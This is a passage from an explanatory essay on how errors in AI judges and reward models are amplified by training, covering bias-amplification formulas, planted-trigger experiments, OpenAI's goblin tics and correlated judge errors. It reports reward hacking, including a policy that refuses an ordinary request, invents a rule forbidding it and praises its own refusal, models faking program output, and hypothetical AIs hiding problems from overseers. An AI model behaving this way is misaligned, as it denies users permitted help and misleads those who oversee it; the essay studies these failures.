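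In its recommendations for safety research, Anthropic distinguishes the reward a developer uses from an ideal reward that nobody can observe, and grants that the difference between them may not matter in some cases, as the tolerant view holds. The difference becomes dangerous when a model is capable enough to predict where the two rewards differ. Anthropic compares this to a student with a less intelligent teacher, who can learn which wrong answers the teacher will mark as correct and give those. A judge's error rate can thus be harmless in training one model and harmful in training its more capable successor, even if the judge hasn't changed.

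### How small decisions can add up to a large harm

The low-stakes assumption limits the effect of any one decision, but a pattern across many decisions can have a much larger effect. *Unexploitable search*, another proposal from the UK institute, concerns choices that the reward leaves open. For example, many different answers to a request for research advice may all deserve full marks. A misaligned AI could earn a high reward each time by giving sound advice, while the omissions accumulate because it never mentions what the researchers had overlooked.

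Ties between brisk and warm comments leave a similar opening, which a judge's steady preference for warmth can fill without any hidden aim.

*Unexploitable search* proposes a remedy in the form of a game between two models, Bob and Alice. Bob secretly chooses a test meant to flag bad answers, and Alice then writes an answer. Bob wins if the test flags her answer and he can write another that scores about as well and isn't flagged. With unlimited computing power, Alice's best strategy is to choose at random among all the high-scoring answers, which leaves no room for a hidden pattern. Whether the game would work with realistic limits on computing power is an open question.

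Christiano himself warned that a low-stakes situation can be very risky. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change to its infrastructure or government would happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous damage there if people couldn't understand what it was doing, because they wouldn't know which changes to stop.

He also wrote a story about a society that handles AI fairly competently and fails anyway. At first, people can see when something has gone wrong, such as when an AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme or a factory colludes with its auditors. Developers respond sensibly by penalising such behaviour in training and adding more audits and sensors. Over time the economy grows too complicated for anyone to follow, and people depend on AI systems to tell them whether anything is wrong. Those systems have learned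 to prevent reports of trouble, and eventually the methods for detecting problems fail without any report showing it.

Christiano thought the story less likely than not, and a biased judge of prose is far less serious than the collapse it describes. But the premise that developers can correct errors has the same weakness, because they can only fix the errors they notice. Users have little reason to report an answer that flatters them, so a judge that rewards flattery may lead to few complaints.

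## Consistent errors and how training amplifies them

The idea that a judge's wrong verdicts cancel out works best for random errors, which favour no particular kind of answer. It fails for consistent errors because they push training in the same direction, and collecting more verdicts only makes that push more reliable. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports such biases, related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy, across five current reward models.

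### From a slight lean to a habit

When training includes a drift penalty, mathematicians know exactly what the best policy looks like for any optimisation pressure β. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the result to work out when unwanted behaviour grows:

probability after training = probability before × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1. Ideal training therefore only changes the probabilities of answers that the starting model could already have written, weighting each one by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

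All answers to a prompt share the same Z, so it drops out when we compare them:

odds after training = odds before × e^(β × difference in reward)

Suppose a policy opens 1 per cent of its comments on business plans with "Picture this". These comments are exactly as good as the others, but the judge scores them 0.1 higher because of the phrase. The breakfast-van rubric gives 0.1 for being encouraging, the least important of its four criteria. With β at 20, training multiplies the odds of the phrase by e^(20 × 0.1), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1:99 to 7.4:99, so the phrase opens about 7 per cent of comments.

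Suppose the developer then builds two more generations of the model, each starting with the habits of the one before, and uses the same judge each time.

| Model | Odds of the phrase | Share of answers | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 to 99 | 1% | |
| First generation | 7.4 to 99 | 7% | 6 |
| Second generation | 55 to 99 | 36% | 29 |
| Third generation | 403 to 99 | 80% | 45 |

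The judge's error is the same size in every round, but the phrase spreads most in the last round. A developer who checked the first generation would have found the phrase in 7 in 100 comments and might reasonably have moved on.

Three rounds at β = 20 have the same effect as one round at β = 60, because the exponents add. They can also add within one training run if the developer measures drift against the most recent policy, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.

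A β of 20 is reasonable. The GRPO experiments described earlier used a drift penalty with a weight of 0.04, which corresponds to β = 25, although GRPO also rescales the rewards, so the comparison is rough. The assumption that each generation inherits the phrase from the last is less secure. It holds if the developer fine-tunes each new model on the old one's answers, but fails if someone filters the phrase out first.

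### When a habit grows and when it doesn't

"Picture this" was an easy case because nothing else distinguished the answers that contained it. Real answers differ in many ways at once, so the fate of a habit depends on the company it keeps. Shapira and colleagues' first theorem covers the general case. Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the behaviour's frequency = covariance of g and e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

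where the covariance, taken over the starting model's answers to a prompt, is positive if the behaviour tends to occur in answers with large weights. The proof takes a line. Z is the average weight, so the behaviour's frequency after training is the average of g × weight, divided by Z. Subtracting the original frequency leaves the covariance divided by Z.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

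change = p × (1 − p) × (average weight with the behaviour − average weight without it) ÷ Z

where p is the starting frequency. In the "Picture this" example, that gives 0.01 × 0.99 × (7.39 − 1) ÷ 1.064, or 5.9 percentage points, which matches the table.

Shapira and colleagues' second theorem covers weak optimisation pressure, where the change in how common the behaviour is roughly equals β times the covariance between the behaviour and the reward itself. If that covariance is positive on average across prompts, the behaviour becomes more common under any sufficiently weak pressure. The theorem requires no minimum bias, and the bias needn't be present on every prompt.

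Strong training pressure can make a habit more common even when weak pressure makes it rarer. Suppose answers without a certain flourish always earn 0.5, while answers with it earn 0.4 nineteen times in twenty and 0.9 once in twenty. The flourish lowers the average reward to 0.425, and at β = 1 training makes it slightly rarer. At β = 20, the rare answers that earn 0.9 are weighted so heavily that the odds of the flourish rise about 150-fold. A developer who first tried training at β = 1 would see the flourish become rarer and wrongly expect the same at β = 20.

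Picking answers has a similar effect to training on them. In best-of-N selection, a developer draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward, perhaps as an example for the next model to imitate. If 1 per cent of the model's answers open with "Picture this", and those answers always beat the rest, the best of 16 will open with the phrase about 15 per cent of the time. Shapira and colleagues also prove a version of their covariance result for best-of-N selection.

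The formulas also show that a biased judge does no damage when the habit it favors brings other faults that lose as much reward as the bias adds. If "Picture this" tends to introduce vaguer comments, which lose 0.1 for clarity, that loss cancels the judge's bonus for the phrase, and training doesn't change how often the phrase appears.

A habit also hardly grows if the starting model almost never shows it, because p × (1 − p) is then close to zero. Sevenfold growth turns one answer in a million into seven in a million. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model which is confident of a fact, whatever the user believes, rarely agrees with false beliefs about it, so training has little agreement to amplify.

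Real training is even less likely than the formula suggests to amplify very rare habits, because it can reward only the answers that the policy happens to write. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) turned this into a prediction using exposure, the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per training step. Exposure is the number of answers per step multiplied by how often the policy produces a worthless pattern and how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

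Their policy, a small model solving mathematics problems, almost never produced the 14 patterns they studied (only 19 of 174,760 answers contained one), so they planted the patterns in its fine-tuning data in several different amounts. In 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges, the policy learned to exploit a flaw in the judge. In all 12, the first pattern to increase sharply was the one with the highest exposure, meaning the number of wrongly rewarded answers per step. In only six was it also the pattern the judge accepted most often. No pattern increased sharply if its starting exposure was below about two.

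All 12 of those runs used hard problems, where a worthless answer may be the only one in its group to get the reward. Its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on an easy problem, where most answers in the group already get the reward and a wrongly rewarded one gains little advantage.

### Planted triggers in arithmetic

Researchers need a task where they know the right answer to see how a consistent error changes what a model can do. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to solve decimal addition and subtraction problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They planted faults in the program that checked the answers. In one version, any answer containing the word "Certainly" earned full marks, whether or not it was right.

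After training with an accurate checker, Qwen got 85.6 per cent of new sums right. Rewarding a random half of its wrong answers lowered that only to 82.2 per cent. The figure was 64.3 per cent when the trigger was "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent when it was "python".

The two words did different damage because each came with a different way of answering. A model that learned to say "Certainly!" still worked through the sum, but once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly all of them earned full marks, so the advantages shrank to zero and the model stopped improving. When a model learned to say "python", it wrote something resembling a program and then invented the output, so every reward for the word also strengthened the habit of making up the result.

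Egashira and colleagues tested this explanation by training OLMo with 51 three-word triggers. For each, they measured how often the untrained model used the phrase and whether its answers with the phrase were better or worse than average. Common phrases that appeared in worse answers led to collapse, and phrases that appeared in better answers led to a plateau. Rarer phrases that appeared in worse answers tended to disappear.

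Two of the triggers show how much the starting frequency matters. Answers containing "Reason step by" or "let me verify" were slightly worse, by almost the same amount for each phrase. But "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8 per cent of the untrained model's answers, and "let me verify" in 5.9 per cent. Training on the first produced a model that repeated its instructions over and over and got 2 per cent of sums right. The second faded away during training, leaving a model that got 89 per cent right.

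A trigger that works only some of the time may do little harm. When the checker rewarded "python" in 80 per cent of cases, training slowed badly but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. When the word worked only half the time, neither model exploited it, and training went almost as well as with an accurate checker. This is probably because a "python" answer then received an average reward of 0.5, and a model could get more by learning to add. The covariance between the word and the reward turns negative once answers without the word are rewarded more than half the time.

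That finding is somewhat reassuring about AI judges, which often change their verdicts between runs. But it depends on honest work earning more reward than the trick. Suppose two comments on a business plan are equally good, and one contains a phrase that the judge rewards half the time. The phrase still increases the average reward, and no alternative earns more.

The checker's overall error rate did not reliably predict these results. In one version, the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, and the models' performance levelled off. The researchers then halved the range of errors by accepting near misses on one side only, and the models did worse, apparently because every wrongly rewarded answer now pushed them in the same direction. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly concluded from a survey of 58 studies that whether a policy can exploit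 an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

### Where a correct sum hides a change of style

Egashira and colleagues scored their models on arithmetic, so some of their results are less reassuring about style. In one test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, learned to add, and caught up, so the researchers classed the effect as a delay. OLMo got around the checker by inserting repeated English words, which confused the language detector. For an English-speaking reader, both models had become much worse.

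The same problem affects the proposed remedy, which is to use an accurate checker for some of the training steps. Using one every ten steps mostly rescued the runs that would otherwise have levelled off. In the "python" runs, this only slowed the collapse, and preventing the collapse took an accurate checker every second step. In most cases, though, the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both checkers.

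That is a success for arithmetic, but when the concern is style, the habit may be the whole fault. A correct sum doesn't help someone who is tired of reading "Certainly!" above it. A developer would first need a judge of tone accurate enough to mark the habit down.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) raises a different objection, that Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, while real checkers have errors of their own, which may be milder. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of faulty software tests that passed some wrong programs. Training against the tests raised the models' reward by 8.37 points without harming their accuracy on new problems.

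### Planted biases in AI judges

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, moved the experiment to open-ended answers. They used two AI judges. One scored each answer against a rubric, and the other looked for a single feature, such as praise for the answer itself. The policy's reward was

rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

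This is the simple model of a consistent error described earlier, with the bias known in advance. The rubric judge surely had biases too, but its score shows what training would have optimized for without the planted bias.

The researchers planted four biases: toward particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. They tried each bias on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B separately in each of the eight settings, and the policy exploited the bias in six.

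| Tasks | Planted bias | Step when exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Layout | Never | |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Phrases of blessing | Never | |

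The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Within each set of tasks, the policy exploited the bias sooner when the ratio was higher. Training strengthens features that accompany good answers along with the qualities that earned those answers their high scores. Self-praise mostly accompanied poor answers, so their low scores initially worked against it. Six runs are too few to establish a general law, but the pattern is what we would expect from the covariance formula.

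Wang and colleagues think the two biases went unexploited because the relevant features were so rare in those tasks. For example, people rarely bless the reader while following a formatting instruction. They add that exploitation might have begun in a much longer run, so "never" in the table means only that it did not start within the run.

Once the policy had found a bias, the difficulty of producing the feature affected how quickly it spread. In five of the six settings, the feature spread rapidly over the next 100 steps. The exception was the layout bias. When asked directly for that layout, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent or more for the other features. Most stylistic habits are easy to produce, so difficulty does little to stop them from spreading.

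Exploiting the bias also reduced the models' ability. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bias toward self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The loss didn't always show up on a general test. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, the self-praising model trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the model trained without the bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge on that test also favored self-praising answers.

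### Judges with faults of their own

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied errors that AI judges made without anyone planting them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) to decide which rubric criteria each answer met. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked those decisions.

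Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the policy had newly met according to its judge, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all new credits

With the weak judge, the rate rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific ones. By the end, the policy appeared to be learning mostly how to obtain marks it hadn't earned. The same judge had wrongly credited only 10.3 per cent of medical criteria when tested on the untrained model's answers. That figure has a different denominator from the training rates, but a developer who knew only that figure would have had little warning.

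The stronger judge did much better. Its rate stayed between 15 and 21 per cent on medical questions and between 19 and 28 per cent on scientific ones, with no upward trend. It made the same kinds of mistake as the weak judge in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often. Both judges gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, or when it implied a claim without stating it. Both also accepted text on the right topic that didn't make the required point, as the breakfast-van judge did when it accepted a remark about challenges as criticism of the sales forecast.

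Training can make a model worse even when the judge applies the rubric perfectly. The panel models compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge against the untrained one. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training had made the answers 1.07 points more complete, but 2.91 points less concise and 0.85 points less accurate.

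Here the consistent error is in the rubrics. About 90 per cent of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent rewarded it for avoiding faults. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be long-winded or misleading. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and relied on AI models for the final comparison, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the direction was the same in all four of their main runs.

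### Judges that reason before they score

A natural response is to use a judge that reasons before scoring. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tests this by treating the scores of one capable model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. The researchers trained smaller judges to imitate those scores. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave a score immediately. The researchers then used these judges to train policies.

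Every judge without reasoning, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, produced policies that eventually scored almost full marks from that judge but lower and lower marks from the standard. A larger judge delayed the decline, but neither a drift penalty nor detailed rubrics prevented it. On a fixed set of answers, the difference between judges with and without reasoning had seemed small. On a scale of agreement with the standard where 100 is perfect, the largest judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters scored 89.3.

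Policies trained with the reasoning judges kept improving by the standard too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. One such policy improved because it had learned to refuse the request, invent a rule that forbade it and praise its own refusal as correct. All 100 answers the researchers inspected followed this pattern, including one to a request for a short essay about good habits. When the researchers rewrote the standard judge's instructions to warn against the trick, the judge still gave high marks. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in the training.

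The sudden improvement resembles the flourish that usually lost marks but occasionally earned many. A more careful judge makes fewer of the common, shallow errors that a policy would find first. But if the judge still gives nearly full marks to a rare kind of answer, enough training can eventually make that kind of answer the norm.

Luck may partly determine which habit emerges. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, describes a toy experiment in which a 2-billion-parameter model graded its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria. Zhong ran it 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order, and all 60 models ended up somewhat different. Some claimed to have feelings, some professed love for the universe, and others wrote strings of hyphenated words. Chance differences between early answers probably determined which habit training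 strengthened. If so, random variation influenced the direction of drift in these runs instead of cancelling out.

### The goblins

OpenAI's goblin metaphors show the same process in a commercial product. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines these as recurring expressions only weakly connected to what the context requires. Finding one takes repeated observations, since a single use of "goblin" may be a good metaphor. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check for both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

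A rise of 175 per cent means the word became 2.75 times as common. For a rare word at β = 20, an extra reward of about 0.05 would be enough to cause that. OpenAI hasn't published the real values, but the bias toward the word could have been that small. The company didn't find the increase especially alarming at the time.

Mentions of creatures rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced where they appeared. One of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, called Nerdy, had instructions to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. It mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

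The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI hasn't specified whether an AI judge produced this reward, but it behaved as a biased judge would. The habit grew even though the bias was absent or reversed in nearly a quarter of the datasets.

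OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. The exponential formula doesn't capture this spread, because it treats each prompt separately and would change only the answers to prompts where the reward applied. A real model uses the same network for every prompt, so a habit it learns in one setting can turn up in another. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a dataset for studying this kind of spread, made by telling a small model to be nerdy and always mention a goblin, then collecting its answers to ordinary questions. For example, when one user asked for the time in Perth, the model first offered some ancient goblin wisdom.

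The habit also passed from one generation of models to the next through training data. OpenAI had used its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and some of them mentioned creatures. A new model that imitated these answers became more likely to write about goblins, so the answers available for the next round contained more goblins. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

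OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4, and mentions of goblins fell. The company also removed the reward that favoured these mentions and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy option.

Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that the instruction appeared twice and barred the model from mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April 2026, more than five months after the first check. The instruction suppressed the habit without removing it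 from the model, and OpenAI's post included a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the creature references back.

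## Errors shared by judges across the industry

A user who tires of ChatGPT's goblins can switch to a rival's assistant, which won't have them if its training didn't reward the same habit. Developers who have several judges vote on each answer expect that if one judge wrongly credits a stock remark about challenges, the others will outvote it. Both remedies depend on the independence premise, that different judges make different mistakes.

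### How many votes a panel is worth

Two judges' errors are correlated if one judge is more likely than usual to be wrong about an answer when the other is. Suppose each judge is wrong on 20 per cent of answers. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4 per cent of answers. A correlation of 0.44 raises that to 11 per cent, so when one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong 55 per cent of the time.

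A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

Averaging the scores of n judges whose errors are independent divides the variance of the error (its average squared size) by n. If the errors are correlated, with an average correlation of c between pairs of judges, each error also overlaps with the other n − 1, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)c. The average is then only as reliable as one taken over a smaller number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

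For nine judges with a correlation of 0.44, that is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99. Nine judges are worth two.

| Average correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The upper limit is 1 ÷ c. Adding judges keeps reducing the noise in the average score, but it doesn't reduce a bonus that all of them give to the same trigger.

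### Shared mistakes on questions with right answers

The figure of 0.44 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

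Kohli then gave the judges 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. The correlation of 0.44 comes from this test. The panel's majority vote was right 92.7 per cent of the time. The best single judge was right 95.5 per cent of the time, and nine independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached 99.5 per cent.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed little of that gap. Kohli tried weighting each judge by its accuracy, and also inferring each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. Neither method closed more than 11 per cent of the gap on any of four datasets, even though the first used the correct answers to set its weights. A third method, which accounts for which judges err together, closed 21 per cent on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority elsewhere.

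Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven developers was equivalent to only 1.93 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Items that are hard for everyone explained at most 14 per cent of the gap on the main test, with difficulty measured by how much the hundred people disagreed.

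Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found similar results in a much larger survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which examined more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models may therefore be worse at catching one another's mistakes.

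Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They measured the resemblance between two models as

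similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Nine judges then marked written answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without a key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the relationship held after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model passed 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of those from a large Llama model, although the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51 per cent.

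The highest correlation comes from forecasting. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.2 independent votes. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

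That 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share faults. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who independently and correctly give a coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads will make identical "errors" however it lands. Bad luck can't explain all of the models' errors, though, because the human forecasters on Metaculus, the site that supplied the questions, were much more accurate than any of the three models.

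Preference training may be one cause of correlated errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a true and a false answer to each question. Among copies of the open model Tulu 3, the correlation was 0.56 before training on preferred and rejected answers and 0.80 afterwards. This increase was among copies of one model, so it doesn't prove that preference training makes rival companies' models more alike. Between models from different developers, the correlation was 0.40.

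### Shared taste

Nearly all of these results concern questions with right answers, so they provide little direct evidence about tone. The closest exception is a test in which Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés suited jobs, then measured each model's error as its difference from the researchers' own ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. Some of that correlation must come from unusual ratings by the researchers, which make every model look wrong in the same direction.

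Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, provide better evidence on taste. Five AI judges and three people rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The Microsoft researchers compared three kinds of agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship:

| Criterion | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
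| Acceptable language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Free of invented claims | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Meets the task's checkable requirements | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

On acceptable language, the criterion closest to style, the judges agreed with one another as well as people did, but they agreed with people only 58 per cent as well as people agreed among themselves, compared with 88 per cent on checkable requirements. If the judges were merely erratic, they would also agree poorly with one another. Mukherjee and colleagues found that averaging more judges moves the result towards the judges' common view rather than the human one. The gap between judges and people could be narrower in English, which dominates most models' training data.

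English material shows a similar pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities rather than text. On ratings of assistants' replies, average agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between a judge and the human labels. On the mistakes that Jev made most confidently across all the tests, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time if the errors had been independent.

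Some of the shared error may be harmless strictness. Jev and the language models gave lower scores than human raters did on six of the seven sets of graded ratings. Taking one point off every answer doesn't affect training with group-relative scoring, which subtracts the group's average, but being strict only about informal prose does.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested one such preference on a small set of 30 pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other had markdown headings and bullet points. Human readers disagreed about which was better almost as often as they agreed. Four of the five AI judges chose the formatted version more often than people did, by 17 to 40 percentage points, while GPT-4o roughly matched the human readers. These pairs are near-ties, but judges made by Google, Anthropic and Meta all leaned the same way, so a panel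 of them would train a policy to use bullet points that many readers don't want.

*LitReview Arena* (2026) found something similar in judgments of literature reviews. Two judges from different companies agreed strongly on every criterion, including those where they matched experts poorly. The researchers suspect that both judges favor fluent, well-formatted text.

Other studies report better results for AI judges. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that well-prompted judges agree with people on subjective tasks at least as well as people agree with one another. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with experts slightly more than the experts agreed among themselves (0.603 against 0.589). The judges in that test decided whether an answer met a stated criterion, which depends more on perception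 than on taste.

Judges' tastes also differ to some extent, as they did over the home-workout answers in the study by Cao and colleagues. Tone has no agreed answer key for counting errors, so Kohli's figure of two votes can't simply be applied to it. But the evidence suggests that a panel's verdict on style is worth fewer votes than the panel has members.

### When one judge has several jobs

Using the same judge at every stage is like using a panel of judges whose errors have a correlation close to 1. Suppose the developer of the breakfast-van assistant uses one judge to choose training examples, give rewards during training and score the finished model. Suppose also that the judge adds 0.1 to the score of any answer with the stock remark about challenges, and that the answers' real quality never changes.

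| Stage | Answers with the remark | Real quality | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| After the judge chooses examples | 30% | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| After the judge gives rewards | 80% | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The developer sees the score rise at both steps, and the final benchmark also shows a gain. These results are consistent because the same mistake affected the data, the rewards and the benchmark.

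Tests of judges can also miss shared errors. RewardBench 2 takes some of its correct answers from agreement between GPT-4o and Claude, so a judge that shares their mistakes will look more accurate than it is. Kohli used the older version of RewardBench for that reason.

The problem also arises when the judge is only related to the model that supplied the training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the trained copies against each other.

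The leakage score measures how much a student gains when its own teacher is the judge. If GPT-4o's student wins 60 per cent of contests judged by GPT-4o and 40 per cent of those judged by Gemini, its average is 50 per cent. Its gain is 20 per cent, because 60 is a fifth higher than 50. The leakage score is the average of the two students' gains. For GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral-7B as the student, it was 23.6 per cent. The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

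| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| One learned from the other | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Much of the bias comes from style. In a later test, another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, and the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. The judges favoured their own students' answers even though they could not reliably recognise them. Leakage was greater on subjective tasks such as writing than on mathematics.

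Leakage was much lower, at 5.2 per cent, when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers and the students learned from those choices. Choosing between answers is closer to an AI judge's usual job in training, so the larger figures apply mainly to companies that train on another model's prose.

Leakage between GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero. This may mean that neither judge was biased toward its own student, but the score depends on the difference between two judges, so it can't detect a preference that both share.

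### How concentrated judge use is

Companies rarely disclose which judge trained which model, so the clearest evidence comes from open datasets and benchmarks. UltraFeedback is a popular collection of prompts and answers for preference training. According to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), it contains 255,864 answers from 17 models, and GPT-4 scored each answer for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes that these scores matched human judgments only 59 to 68 per cent of the time.

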